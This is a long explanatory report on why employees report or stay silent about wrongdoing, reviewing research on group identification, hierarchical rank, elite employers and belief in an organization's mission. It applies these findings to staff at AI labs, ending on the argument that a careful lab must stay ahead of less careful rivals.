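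At an AI lab, a close-knit safety team might be quick to challenge another team's decision but slow to report its own mistakes. In a small lab where all the staff feel like one team, every wrongdoer would be a teammate, so cohesion would discourage reporting throughout the company.

### Groups within groups

A workgroup belongs to an organization, which belongs to an industry and a society, and a person can identify with several of these at once. Anvari and colleagues built their model of whistleblowing on this idea, and Anvari's doctoral thesis, *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing* (2018), describes the model in detail. The model distinguishes the offending group, which is responsible for the wrongdoing, from a larger "superordinate" group whose values the wrongdoing violates. If a research team fabricates data, for example, the team is the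 offending group and the scientific community is the superordinate group.

A scientist who identifies strongly with the scientific community should see the fabrication as a threat to something she is part of. If she thinks she can change the team from within, she will probably take her objections to her colleagues first. According to the model, she is most likely to blow the whistle if she identifies only weakly with the team, has little influence over it and believes that an outside body could make it change.

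An employee can come to see more people as part of the offending group. Thomas Drake, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), first reported his team to the agency's senior management. When nothing happened, he went to the Department of Defense and other government officials, and when that failed too, he went to the media. Anvari interprets each step as a response to inaction by the people Drake had just told, which led Drake to regard a larger group as complicit. An employee could therefore move from internal reporting to external whistleblowing without changing his loyalties, only because he trusts fewer people to act.

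Anvari would call even Drake's first report whistleblowing, because senior managers were outside the team. Most researchers would call it internal. Anvari's definition helps explain why an employee who readily reports a teammate to the company may be reluctant to report the company to a regulator. The company is the larger group she is protecting when she reports a teammate, but it is the offending group when she goes to a regulator.

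The evidence for the model is promising but limited. Anvari cites a study in which accountants who identified more strongly with their profession were more willing to report a breach of its code of conduct. Anvari's own tests gave the model some initial support and suggested that people who identify with the larger group feel responsible for correcting the wrong.

### Loyalty to people in general

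In September 2020 a memo became public in which Sophie Zhang, a recently fired Facebook employee, alleged that the company had knowingly let politicians around the world misuse its platform. She described being "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, use her case to argue that loyalty can be a reason to speak up as well as to stay silent. They expected people who value loyalty to be more willing to report wrongdoing when they think abstractly, because abstract thinking draws attention to large groups such as society rather than to particular colleagues.

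They tested this in three studies with 929 people in total. In the first, they measured abstract thinking by asking whether people would describe tasks by their purpose or method. Analyzing a dataset, for instance, could be "identifying trends" or "comparing numbers". Participants then wrote about loyalty or fairness and judged survey answers from a fellow online worker who had plainly lied. More abstract thinkers judged the answers more harshly if they had written about loyalty, but abstract thinking made no significant difference among those who had written about fairness. The contrast between the groups was statistically significant but small.

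The second study used distance in time to encourage abstract thinking. The researchers told participants that another worker had done a task carelessly either 24 hours or 12 months earlier. After writing about loyalty, participants rated the worker's rule-breaking at 5.09 out of 7 when it was a year old and 4.44 when it was a day old. After writing about fairness, they rated the year-old rule-breaking lower (4.76) than the day-old rule-breaking (5.41). The researchers had not predicted this reversal and suggest that recent misconduct may provoke stronger feelings.

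The comparisons within each group relied on one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm a difference in the expected direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the effect of distance in the loyalty group would have just missed the usual threshold for significance.

The third study is the most relevant to the question of serving humanity because it measured how strongly people identified with their community, their country and all humanity. More abstract thinkers identified slightly more with all humanity. Among people who placed a high value on loyalty, but not among those who valued it less, identifying with all humanity was associated with greater approval of whistleblowing in two stories, one about a political aide and the other about a researcher whose lab used questionable methods.

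The study was correlational, so it can't show that identifying with humanity makes anyone more willing to report. The link was also weak, and participants judged whether whistleblowing was acceptable without risking their own jobs. Van Houwelingen and colleagues note that all their scenarios involved individual offenders. They did not test cases in which a whole group is responsible, which is the situation facing an employee who criticizes her company's policy.

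### When the employer claims to act for humanity

At most companies, employees can easily tell the firm's interests from the public's. If a furniture maker saved money by using a toxic glue, its employees would know this was bad for the public. A mission-driven lab makes the two harder to tell apart by saying that its success will benefit everyone.

Its employees could take that claim as permission to criticize. If the lab exists to serve humanity, someone who exposes a danger to the public is loyal to the lab's purpose even if she embarrasses its leaders. Waytz and colleagues similarly proposed presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. The federal survey offers some support. Government agencies also exist to serve the public, and the employees who cared most about the public were the most likely to report wrongdoing. A public purpose evidently doesn't stop such people from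 reporting their employer, at least through internal channels.

But employees could also come to see the lab as humanity's representative. Criticism that damaged the lab would then seem to harm everyone, and loyalty to the public would become a reason to keep quiet. Van Houwelingen and colleagues allow for such a reversal, since they expect abstract thinking to discourage whistleblowing when a report would help a small group at the expense of a larger one. An employee who believed the world needed her lab might see a colleague's public complaint that way, as a private grievance that put a vital project at risk.

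Two researchers at the same lab could therefore both score high on a scale of identification with all humanity and still disagree about whether to criticize the lab in public. To predict which of them would speak up, one would also need to know how each thinks harm to the lab would affect everyone else.

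## Does high rank or an elite employer free people to object, or quiet them?

High rank probably makes people less likely to see anything wrong with their organization, and somewhat more willing to report it when they do. In a large survey of US federal employees, the first effect outweighed the second, so senior people reported less overall. There is much less evidence about prestigious employers. Close studies of consulting firms suggest that belonging to an elite makes employees more compliant, but these studies concern long hours and heavy demands more than wrongdoing.

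### Two predictions about rank

Psychologists taught that a leader was supposed to uphold the group's norms, yet also have enough status to change them. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, reconciled these ideas by proposing that people earn credit with a group by doing its work well and meeting its expectations, and can later use that credit to depart from those expectations. For example, a programmer who has rescued three product launches can tell a meeting that the fourth should not go ahead, but if a new hire said the same, her colleagues might wonder whether she understood the product.

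Jill Graham's 1986 account of principled dissent points the same way, since people who control resources are hard to punish.

Kennedy agrees that rank gives people the freedom to object, but argues that gaining it makes them less likely to see the need. As people advance, they identify more with the group and come to accept its morality as their own. In the Ethical Systems interview *Why Promotion Is a Moral Hazard*, she explained why this could distort their judgment. When people identify strongly with a group, their self-worth is tied to it. An ethical flaw then threatens them more than a blunder does, because it seems to reveal what the group is really like, while a blunder looks like a fixable fluke. People who have climbed a hierarchy have also spent years in it and feel responsible for its practices, so they have more reason to defend those practices.

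Both predictions can be true, because Hollander's is about what a person can get away with saying and Kennedy's is about what the person comes to think. A vice president might be able to criticize a product launch safely but see nothing wrong with it.

Many employees doubt that their superiors will take responsibility for the organization's ethics. In Kennedy's survey, 73% of respondents believed that advancing in a hierarchy makes people more responsible for those ethics, but only 42% thought that power inclines people to take on that responsibility. The share who said that advancing makes people less ethical was also 42%.

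### What senior federal employees reported

In *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent*, Kennedy and Cameron Anderson (2017) tested the two predictions in three studies. The first used answers from 11,162 US federal employees to a 1992 government survey, an earlier round of the one that Dungan and colleagues analyzed. Executives had 64% lower odds of having reported wrongdoing than employees at the lowest rank.

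A 64% reduction in the odds of reporting differs from a 64% reduction in the reporting rate. If 16% of the lowest-ranked employees reported something, their odds of reporting would be 16 to 84, or about 0.19. Reducing those odds by 64% gives about 0.07, which means about 6% of the executives would report, well under half the rate of the lowest-ranked employees.

That comparison includes people who told only family or friends, which is not whistleblowing under the standard definition. When Kennedy and Anderson left out such reports, executives had 47% lower odds of reporting. From the same starting point of 16%, their rate would be about 9%. Part of the original gap therefore came from junior employees who told only family or friends about wrongdoing.

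The survey asked employees whether they had reported wrongdoing only if they said they had seen some in the past year. An executive could therefore count as not reporting either because she kept quiet or because she saw nothing.

Kennedy's dissertation, which used the same survey, separates seeing wrongdoing from reporting it. It found that 17% of employees said they had seen wrongdoing, and 51% of those reported it to someone other than a friend, relative or coworker. The survey sorted employees into five levels, from trade workers and laborers to executives. With each step up, the odds of having seen wrongdoing fell by 22%. But among employees who had seen it, the odds of reporting it rose by 16% with each step.

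To see how these effects combine, suppose 17% of the people at one level see wrongdoing and 51% of them report it, so about 8.7% of everyone at that level makes a report. One level up, suppose about 14% see wrongdoing and 55% of them report it, or about 7.5% of that level. A smaller share of the higher level makes a report, even though those who see wrongdoing are slightly more likely to report it.

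Higher-ranking employees were less likely to see wrongdoing, and those who did see it were more likely to report it, but the evidence for the second finding is weaker. It only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the first effect was far too large to put down to chance. Higher-ranking employees also cared less about confidentiality and protection from reprisal, which plausibly explains why witnesses among them were more likely to report. Once Kennedy took this into account, rank no longer predicted whether witnesses reported. That is roughly what one would expect from Graham and Hollander.

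The same distinction helps explain some older findings that seem to contradict Kennedy and Anderson's. Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, describe a 1984 analysis by Miceli and Near of an earlier federal survey. Whistleblowers in that survey tended to have higher positions and pay than employees who saw wrongdoing and did nothing. Several other studies found no link between position and whistleblowing. Comparisons between whistleblowers and silent witnesses leave out people who saw nothing, so they cannot detect an effect of rank on what people see, which is where rank matters most if Kennedy is right.

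### Why senior people might see less wrongdoing

Identification is only one possible reason why higher-ranking employees saw less wrongdoing. The 1992 survey did not measure identification, so Kennedy substituted how fairly employees thought the agency had treated them in promotions, awards, training and job assignments. Higher-ranking employees felt more fairly treated, and this explained part of the link. But perceived fairness is a poor substitute for identification in a study of rank, because executives have been promoted and so have good reason to think the agency awards promotions fairly, whether or not they take its failures personally.

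Senior people may also come across less wrongdoing. A warehouse worker can watch equipment disappear that an executive sees only as a line in a budget. Subordinates also have good reason to hide misconduct from someone who could fire them for it. Respondents to the survey were asked about direct evidence and told not to count rumors or newspaper stories, so an executive who only suspected something should have answered no.

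Another possibility is that executives fix problems instead of reporting them. A manager who discovers a fraudulent invoice can cancel the payment and discipline whoever submitted it, and may not think of this as telling anyone. This explanation fits the data less well, because it predicts that high-ranking witnesses would report less than other witnesses, but they reported slightly more. It could still be partly right if, by the time of the survey, executives had forgotten the problems they had solved or no longer thought of them as wrongdoing.

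Executives may also have approved the activity that others considered wasteful. Kennedy acknowledges that higher-ranking people are more responsible for an organization's policies and may hesitate to criticize them for that reason. Someone who defends her own decision is protecting herself, and would do so even if she didn't identify with the agency. At an AI lab, it would be hard to distinguish self-protection from identification, because the people senior enough to stop a model's release are often the people who planned it.

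Kennedy also expected the link between rank and silence to be stronger among long-serving employees, who had had more time to absorb the agency's values, but it was no stronger. Time in government is a rough measure of time in a given agency, since people move between agencies, but the results don't support the idea that executives gradually learn to see their agency's practices as acceptable.

### What happens when researchers hand out rank

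Experiments can show whether rank itself changes people, because researchers can assign it at random. In their second study, Kennedy and Anderson randomly assigned ranks to 271 people. Those given high rank had 75% lower odds of dissenting from the group's decision. For example, if 40% of the other participants had objected, about 14% of the high-ranking ones would have.

In an experiment in Kennedy's dissertation, participants believed they were interacting with a group, and the researchers randomly picked some of them to advance in its hierarchy. The group then considered whether to lie to earn extra money from the study. Participants with high rank identified more with the group and objected less. Those with low rank objected about as often as comparison participants who received no rank. So gaining rank made people object less, and timidity among junior members did not explain the difference.

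In Kennedy and Anderson's second study, high rank also made participants who wanted the group to lie less likely to object when it chose honesty. Rank seems to have made people go along with whatever the group decided, rather than corrupting them as such. Kennedy finds this somewhat reassuring, because people who identify with a group as they rise can adopt its good practices as well as its bad ones. In one of her studies, participants objected far less to an ethical norm than to an unethical one. An organization with sound practices might therefore benefit from senior people's reluctance to challenge them. That reluctance would become a problem only if circumstances changed and a previously safe practice became unsafe.

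Kennedy and Anderson propose that higher rank increases identification, which in turn reduces dissent. They estimated this indirect effect in their second study, but the confidence interval excluded zero only when they controlled for gender. Without that control, the data were compatible with no indirect effect. Random assignment should make such a control unnecessary, and a result that depends on one is fragile.

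Their third study tested the explanation more directly by varying whether participants had an opportunity to identify with the group. High rank reduced dissent only when they had that opportunity, lowering the odds by 68% (odds ratio 0.32). Because the researchers controlled the opportunity themselves, this is better evidence than the indirect effect in the second study, which relied on a correlation.

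Two of the experiments in Kennedy's dissertation found no effect of rank on dissent. One used priming, in which researchers bring the idea of power to mind without putting anyone in a working hierarchy. The priming increased identification but did not change dissent.

The other study involved 60 adults in groups of six. Members introduced themselves online and gave out points to choose a leader. Half of the participants then read that the group had given them 34 points and chosen them as leader, and the rest heard nothing about the result. Each group played a company that faced a takeover and had been offered a truce by its rival. They could accept the truce in good faith, at some risk, or use the time to prepare defenses, which would leave each member of the other team with $8 instead of a possible $12. Before giving their own view, participants saw scripted messages in which four supposed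 teammates all favored exploiting the truce.

Leaders rated this decision as more ethical than the other participants did (4.74 against 3.72 on a 7-point scale). They did not rate it as more competent, so they were not simply pleased with everything the group did. Leaders were no less likely to object, but very few people in either condition objected strongly. Dissent averaged 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 6, which left little room for rank to reduce it. Kennedy suspects that participants worried about losing their own payment if the truce went wrong.

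In the same experiment, some participants listed the ethical virtues that mattered in the negotiation before they saw what the group wanted. Kennedy had expected this to make leaders more willing to object, since they would have both a standard in mind and the freedom to act on it. It made no difference to their objections or to how ethical they thought the decision was. With only 60 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that a brief reminder of one's principles undoes the influence of rank.

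All of these participants held their rank for less than an hour. A real promotion brings authority over people you see every day, usually more pay, and often a part in the decisions that others might criticize, so its effect could be much larger. It could also be smaller. Leaders in the laboratory have just learned that strangers like them, and their pleasure at this may explain some of their generosity toward those strangers. In a real job, that pleasure may fade over the years as people disappoint them.

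Kennedy also suggests that who gave a person their rank may matter. The leaders in her experiments got their position from the same group whose decision they were judging. She thinks people might conform to those who gave them rank and be more independent of everyone else, though she has not tested this. If she is right, a research director whom a lab's founder promoted would be slow to criticize the founder's plans, while a scientist who arrived with a reputation already established in the field would owe the lab much less.

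### How colleagues treat a senior objector

Hollander's idea also implies that groups should tolerate objections more readily from people with standing. In *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments that tested something close to this: how people react when a colleague refuses to go along with a questionable practice, and whether the colleague's formal authority makes a difference. The people judging the colleague had mostly gone along with the practice themselves, as coworkers often have.

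In the first experiment, 239 working adults recalled a time when they let a coworker's unethical behavior pass. They then rated the warmth of another colleague who had known about it. The researchers varied whether participants were asked to think of a colleague who took a stand or one who did nothing, and whether that colleague had formal authority. Participants rated colleagues without authority as colder if they took a stand than if they did nothing (4.10 against 4.63 on a 7-point scale), but rated colleagues with authority as warmer if they took a stand (4.43 against 4.00).

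Wellman and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect of each role. Coworkers expect a manager to set ethical standards, so they see a manager who objects as doing the job. They expect a junior employee to follow established practice, and may see one who objects as pursuing a personal agenda at the group's expense.

The other two experiments were less encouraging for managers. In one, 134 students worked on a business case about importing handmade rugs, with teammates who were actually a computer program. In some sessions, a teammate refused to finish because children might have made the rugs. Refusing lowered an ordinary member's warmth rating from 5.56 to 3.82. A leader's rating also fell, but by about half as much, from 5.61 to 4.70.

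Authority also affected how people said they would treat an objector. In an experiment about a hiring exercise with racist and sexist overtones, 186 full-time employees rated how likely they would be to pressure someone who did or didn't object, be deliberately unfriendly to them, or take similar actions. Objecting raised the average rating from 1.42 to 1.85 out of 7 when the person had a low-level job, but made no significant difference when the person had a senior one. Junior objectors received the highest average rating, though few participants planned to punish anyone.

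The same experiment included people whose influence came from expertise instead of formal authority, and Wellman and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern for them. A leading scientist at an AI lab who has no one reporting to her would probably get some, but not all, of the protection that a manager gets.

These results make it harder to blame senior people's silence on fear of their colleagues. Senior employees would suffer least for objecting, but they also seem the least likely to see a problem. Kennedy concludes that if junior people see a problem but are afraid to raise it, and senior people could raise it but do not see it, only outsiders are left to challenge the practice.

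The results could be different for public criticism, which Wellman and colleagues did not test. Every objector in their experiments spoke within the group, about clear ethical issues such as child labor and discrimination. Colleagues who expect a vice president to raise ethical concerns in a meeting may also expect her to defend the company on television. If she criticized it there instead, her rank might make them angrier, because outsiders would pay more attention to what she said.

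### The cautious middle

Dissent may not rise or fall steadily with rank. The sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman argued in *Middle-Status Conformity* (2001) that people and firms in the middle of a status order conform the most. In their account, those at the top are secure enough to do something unusual, those at the bottom have little standing to lose, and those in the middle still hope to rise and could easily fall. Phillips and Zuckerman found this pattern in two markets, legal services in Silicon Valley and investment advice. Advising clients to sell a stock offends the company that issued it, and analysts of middling reputation were the most reluctant to do so.

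If the idea holds in an AI lab, a celebrated scientist and an intern on a three-month contract might both criticize the lab more readily than a newly promoted team leader. Kennedy looked for this pattern in the federal survey and found no significant sign of it. But the survey recorded formal rank, while Phillips and Zuckerman's argument is about how much respect a person gets from others. A mid-level civil servant with a secure job may feel much less vulnerable than a stock analyst whose reputation depends on the next annual ranking.

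### The pull of a prestigious employer

Employer prestige, which even new recruits share, seems to strengthen identification with the employer. In Mael and Ashforth's 1992 survey, alumni who thought their college was more prestigious identified with it more. This is a correlation, and alumni's affection for their college could well make them overrate its prestige.

Current and former employees of a prestigious firm may also stay quiet to protect their own job prospects, even if they don't identify with the firm. A respected employer's name on a résumé helps a person get the next job. If a scandal ruins the employer's reputation, everyone who has worked there loses some of that benefit, including people who left years ago and felt no attachment to the place.

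Researchers have studied elite identity most closely in management consulting, which also hires top graduates, pays them well and works them hard. In *The Best and the Brightest* (2006), Mats Alvesson and Maxine Robertson examined how consulting firms and their staff build the idea that consultants are an elite. They argue that people who see themselves this way hold themselves to demanding standards, so their managers need to supervise them less.

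In *Resisting Resistance*, Kärreman and Alvesson (2009) asked why consultants at a large firm put up with conditions that many of them disliked, including very long hours. They use the term "counter-resistance" for the ways the consultants talked themselves and each other out of objecting. For instance, a consultant who prides himself on being ambitious and capable might worry that protesting about overtime would make him look unable to cope, so he might complain to friends and keep working the same hours.

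People who are proud of belonging to an elite can also worry that they don't really belong. In *Elite Identity and Status Anxiety*, Michael Gill (2015) found this among management consultants. An anxious member has particular reason to avoid dissent, because colleagues could take it as proof that he was never good enough.

The same thing could happen at a leading AI lab. An engineer who doubts a safety decision may consider her colleagues among the best in the world and conclude that they have understood something she has missed. That conclusion would be comfortable, and also reasonable, since such colleagues often do know more. But everyone on the team could be reasoning the same way about everyone else.

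The consulting studies are a limited guide to such cases. A consultant who tolerates overtime gives up his own evenings, but he might not tolerate a danger to the public. Ethnographers spend long periods in one or a few firms, so they can see how people talk themselves out of complaining, but they don't compare them with similar people at ordinary firms. The comparison matters because employees in unglamorous jobs also complain about their hours and do nothing.

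Prestige might make public dissent easier in some ways. Journalists and legislators pay attention to someone from a famous company, so a critic has more reason to think speaking out will achieve something. Other employers also want to hire people who have worked there.

Much may depend on how long a person has been with the organization. Vadera and colleagues report that newer employees have tended to favor external whistleblowing and longer-serving ones internal reporting, although several studies found no difference. In 63 legal cases about wrongful firing, whistleblowers who reported outside the organization had generally worked there for less time than those who reported internally. Newcomers may not know the internal channels, may identify less with the organization, and have had less time to earn the kind of credit Hollander describes. A fast-growing lab has many newcomers, whose attachment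 rests mainly on its prestige. They might be more willing than longer-serving colleagues to go to a regulator, but less able to get their managers to listen.

### When the best people can always leave

Leading AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most employees. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* listed a series of prominent departures. Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the startup Thinking Machines Lab and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Several researchers whom Meta had recruited at great expense had soon left.

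This ought to weaken any one employer's hold. A researcher with offers from two rivals need not fear unemployment if she criticizes her lab. She may also identify with it less. Someone who has worked at three labs in five years might see herself mainly as a machine-learning scientist and want to uphold the standards of that wider profession. According to Axios, top researchers say they care a great deal about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, none of which requires a lasting bond with a particular company.

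But changing jobs can easily take the place of speaking up. A researcher who dislikes a lab's direction can accept a rival's offer, tell her friends why, and say something gracious in public. She has acted on her objection without the strain on her identity that open criticism brings, but her colleagues have lost the person best placed to object. Someone who could not leave so easily might have stayed and argued.

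Her new employer may not want a public critic either. Axios describes the leading labs as one tightly connected ecosystem. They compete for the same small pool of staff while also investing in each other, buying each other's services and relying on the same cloud providers. If a researcher publicly attacks one lab, managers at the others will hear about it, and some may wonder whether they would be next. Others might be delighted to hire a rival's critic. It is hard to say which reaction is more common, because news coverage of departures reports who moved but seldom whom a lab decided not to approach.

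Most employees also benefit little from mobility. Only a small group of researchers can command extraordinary pay and choose among the labs. A recruiter or policy analyst at the same lab may find it much harder to get an equivalent job. A financial adviser to wealthy technology workers told Axios that even engineers with successful careers worry about what would happen if their good fortune ended.

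Some researchers who are now in demand expect their advantage to shrink, fearing that AI systems will take over more of the work of developing new models and labs will need their expertise less. This could push them toward dissent, since criticism would be less risky for them now than later. It could just as well make them hold on to their current position, because they might not get another like it.

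## Does believing in the organization's mission make criticism harder?

Belief in a mission probably makes people more willing to excuse wrongdoing that seems to serve it, but it also leads them to expect more of the organization. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether they think this particular organization is necessary to achieve the goal. No one seems to have measured how often a mission keeps employees from criticizing their employer in public. The closest research examines whether charity staff report wrongdoing less than business employees do, and its results conflict. At AI labs, the strongest reason for silence may be the argument that a careful developer has to stay ahead of less careful ones, rather than any feeling about the mission.

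### Devotion to the work

People can believe in a purpose without caring much about the organization that claims to serve it. One way to tell belief in the purpose from attachment to the organization is to ask how an employee would feel if a competitor reached the goal first. A malaria researcher who cared only about the purpose would be delighted if another institute produced the vaccine, while a colleague attached to their own institute might have mixed feelings.

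Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed US zookeepers and then tested the resulting ideas in a survey of more than 900. Many keepers saw their work as a calling in a sense that goes back to the Protestant reformers, a duty to do the work their gifts had fitted them for. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful, identified more with their occupation, and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* lists dangerous conditions and low salaries among the complications of such work.

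A sense of calling makes zookeepers easier to exploit, because a zoo can pay little and ask a lot of people who feel that quitting would mean abandoning the animals. But in Bunderson and Thompson's study, keepers with a strong calling also held their zoo to a higher standard. The same keeper might therefore put up with unpaid overtime but object fiercely to a cramped enclosure. Bunderson and Thompson did not measure whether keepers reported or publicized poor care, so their study does not show that a calling leads to dissent.

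An AI researcher who feels called to make AI safe could resemble these keepers. She might accept long hours but not a skipped safety test, especially if she thinks she could do the same work elsewhere.

### How a good cause can excuse bad conduct

Believing in an organization's cause can give an employee reasons to say nothing when it misleads people. Suppose a charity tells its donors that it vaccinated 50,000 children when the real number was 40,000. An employee who discovers this might think the exaggeration trivial compared with the lives saved. He might feel that the charity's good record has earned it some forgiveness. Or he might worry that a newspaper story would drive donors away and delight people who oppose vaccines.

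In *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness*, De Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs (2024) use the term "NGO halo" for an exaggerated belief in the goodness of a nongovernmental organization's (NGO's) mission, morals and people. They theorize that this belief can lead to wrongdoing through moral justification (the end justifies the means), moral superiority (the NGO's own values override laws and social norms) or moral naivety (good people don't need checking).

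*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) applied this framework to 34 interviews with NGO staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behavior. The researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo: 45% to naivety, 25% to superiority and 22% to justification. If they are right, the main danger is that people trust their colleagues too much to look for wrongdoing or take it seriously. It is less common for believers to knowingly trade honesty for results.

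The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers sorted the cases into the categories of the framework they were examining and had no comparison group of businesses. Bank employees also trust colleagues who turn out to be dishonest, so such misplaced trust can occur without a noble mission.

De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025) measured the halo with a questionnaire in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*. Two studies with 804 participants in total found that a stronger halo went with more unethical behavior, according to de Bruin Cardoso's summary for ERNOP, a European network of philanthropy researchers. This is a correlation, and it could arise if people who had behaved unethically glorified the cause to justify themselves. Neither study shows that people who idealize their NGO are less willing to report it. In an article for Transforming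 Society, de Bruin Cardoso warns that charities may underestimate the need for oversight when they assume that colleagues will always behave well, and she recommends whistleblowing procedures.

The idea that a good record earns forgiveness resembles moral licensing, in which doing good makes people feel freer to do something bad. List and Momeni tested a version of this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* by hiring more than 1,500 workers for a real job. When the firm introduced corporate social responsibility (doing good beyond its ordinary business), 24% more workers shirked their main duties. List and Momeni think the firm's good works made workers feel entitled to slack off.

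This is good evidence about behavior, because the workers did not know they were in an experiment. It is weaker evidence about silence, because the workers excused their own lapses, whereas an employee who keeps quiet about a charity's false figures is excusing the charity. Shirking also harmed the firm, so the workers were hardly protecting it.

An employer's good works may also discourage misconduct. Burbano and Chiles (2018) found that full-time US workers said they would be less likely to lie to an employer that did good, because they felt a stronger moral obligation. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than the shirking List and Momeni observed. But a sense of obligation could also discourage criticism, if employees come to think they owe the employer their support.

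### Do charity employees report less?

If a mission keeps people quiet, nonprofit employees might report less wrongdoing than business employees. Two small studies of fraud reporting found opposite results. In an experiment in *Are not-for-profit employees more willing (or likely) to be whistleblowers?* (2019), 107 people with a background in bookkeeping or accounting read about a fraud, and nonprofit employees were more likely to say they would report it. Emotional attachment to the employer predicted willingness to report among nonprofit employees but not among business employees. But *Do Employee Fraud Reporting Intentions Differ between For-Profit and Nonprofit Organizations?* (Scheetz, Smalls and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 153 full-time employees, found that business employees were more willing to report.

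The 2019 experiment also tested whether the type of fraud affected people's willingness to report it. People who believe in a charity's mission should be more willing to report theft, which harms the cause, than falsified accounts, which may be intended to help the charity raise money. The experiment found no significant difference, but its 107 participants were divided among four conditions, and about 27 people in each is too few to rule out a modest difference.

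Differences between charities and businesses in employees' willingness to report may also have little to do with mission. In *Perception of Internal Controls Helps Explain Whistleblowing* (2021), Scheetz and three colleagues found that employees' views of their organization's controls and monitoring helped explain the link between type of organization and willingness to report. A small charity with no one responsible for complaints could receive few of them, however its staff felt about the cause.

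Larger surveys have measured whether employees actually reported misconduct. For the Ethics Resource Center's *2007 National Nonprofit Ethics Survey* (2008), interviewers telephoned 558 US nonprofit employees. Fifty-five percent had seen misconduct in the previous year, and 62% of those had reported it to management. The reporting rate for business employees that year was 58%, according to the Standards for Excellence Institute's *National Ethics Survey Shows Decrease in Unethical Behavior on the Job*. Only about 307 nonprofit employees had seen misconduct, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

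Nonprofit employees who kept quiet about misconduct mostly thought that reporting it would achieve nothing or feared retaliation, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Ethics and Nonprofits*. Neither reason depends on believing in the mission. But employees who excused a practice because it helped the mission might not have called it misconduct.

The Ethics Resource Center also found that every employee in a nonprofit with a strong ethical culture who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 35% in nonprofits with a weak one. The first figure is based on roughly ten employees, since about 11% of respondents worked in a strong culture and 17% of those saw misconduct. The same people described the culture and said whether they had reported misconduct, and someone whose earlier complaint led to no action would be likely to call the culture weak.

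These comparisons give little reason to think that working for a good cause makes people report misconduct less in general, and they are even weaker evidence about AI labs. The nonprofit survey covered universities and trade associations as well as charities, and common types of misconduct included misreporting hours and misusing the internet. Few employees would think that exposing a colleague's false timesheet could set back their organization's mission.

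### Holding leaders to their own words

A mission also gives employees a standard their leaders have already endorsed. Edmondson and Cha (2002), in *When Company Values Backfire*, studied a small advertising agency whose chief executive promoted openness, diversity and a sense of community. Many employees said these values were the best thing about the company. Employees also said the worst thing was that the chief executive had violated them, according to a passage from the study quoted on the law-firm blog Adam Smith, Esq. When he decided to expand the company, staff attributed the decision to greed.

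Some of the accusations rested on values that the company's leader had never professed. When he made four long-serving employees shareholders, one worker complained that the company was supposed to have no hierarchy. According to the business magazine CFO, management replied that it had never been organized that way. Edmondson and Cha use the term "value expansion" for cases where employees apply a stated value more widely than the leader intended. The same could happen with "safety" at an AI lab. One researcher may take it to mean thorough testing before each release, and another may think it means never building a more capable model than competitors have. If the lab thoroughly tested and then released a model more capable than its competitors', the first researcher would consider the release responsible and the second would feel betrayed.

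The agency's staff accused their leader in confidential interviews, not in public, and Edmondson and Cha were mainly concerned with cynicism. A cynical employee may leave or stop caring instead of objecting. *Psychological Reactance to Leader Moral Hypocrisy* argues that followers may actively work against the instructions of a leader they consider a moral hypocrite. That reaction isn't principled if the instruction is to behave ethically.

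Other employees notice a gap between their organization's values and its practice and explain it away. *The Procession Goes Inside* (Murcia, del Rio and Annosi, 2025) reports interviews with 17 employees at a consulting firm that promised social responsibility at every step of its work. Many of its projects helped clients automate tasks and cut jobs. The employees acknowledged that the firm did not always consider the social effects of these projects, but all still saw it as a responsible company.

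Murcia and her co-authors found that the consultants reconciled these views in three ways. Some concentrated on a project's benefits and paid little attention to what happened after it ended. One manager said of 200 possible redundancies, "you don't see that happening". Others said that jobs were the client's responsibility, or that the client had not asked or paid for advice on them. Still others assumed that the people affected would move to better work. A few may have been right that the decision belonged to the client.

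The difference between the two firms may come from who was harmed. Staff at the advertising agency thought they were losing influence and equality themselves, while the people who lost their jobs in the consulting firm's case worked elsewhere. If that is what mattered, employees of an AI lab might protest loudly about a broken promise to staff but explain away a risk to the public. However, each study looked at only one firm, and neither was designed to test this.

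### The argument from less careful rivals

Employees who believe in an AI lab's mission may also have a reasoned argument against damaging the lab. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, said staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, understood the risks but were racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, said companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

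Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this lab does.
2. The outcome depends partly on how careful the leading developer is.
3. This lab is more careful than the rivals that would otherwise lead.
4. A lab at the front can do more for safety than one that has fallen behind, for example by studying the most capable models.
5. By competing, the lab does not speed up the race so much that it cancels out this benefit.

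If all five premises are true, the lab makes the world safer by staying at the front. An argument for silence must also assume that public criticism would slow this lab more than its rivals. A critic could drive away recruits, customers or political supporters, who might all go to a less careful competitor. An employee who wants AI to be safe would then have a reason not to publicize her own lab's safety failures.

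An example with invented numbers shows what this reasoning depends on. Suppose the careful lab has a 50% chance of being first to build a dangerous system, and the chance of disaster is 10% if it comes first and 20% if a rival does. The overall risk is then 15%. If criticism cuts the lab's chance of coming first to 45%, the overall risk rises slightly, to 15.5%.

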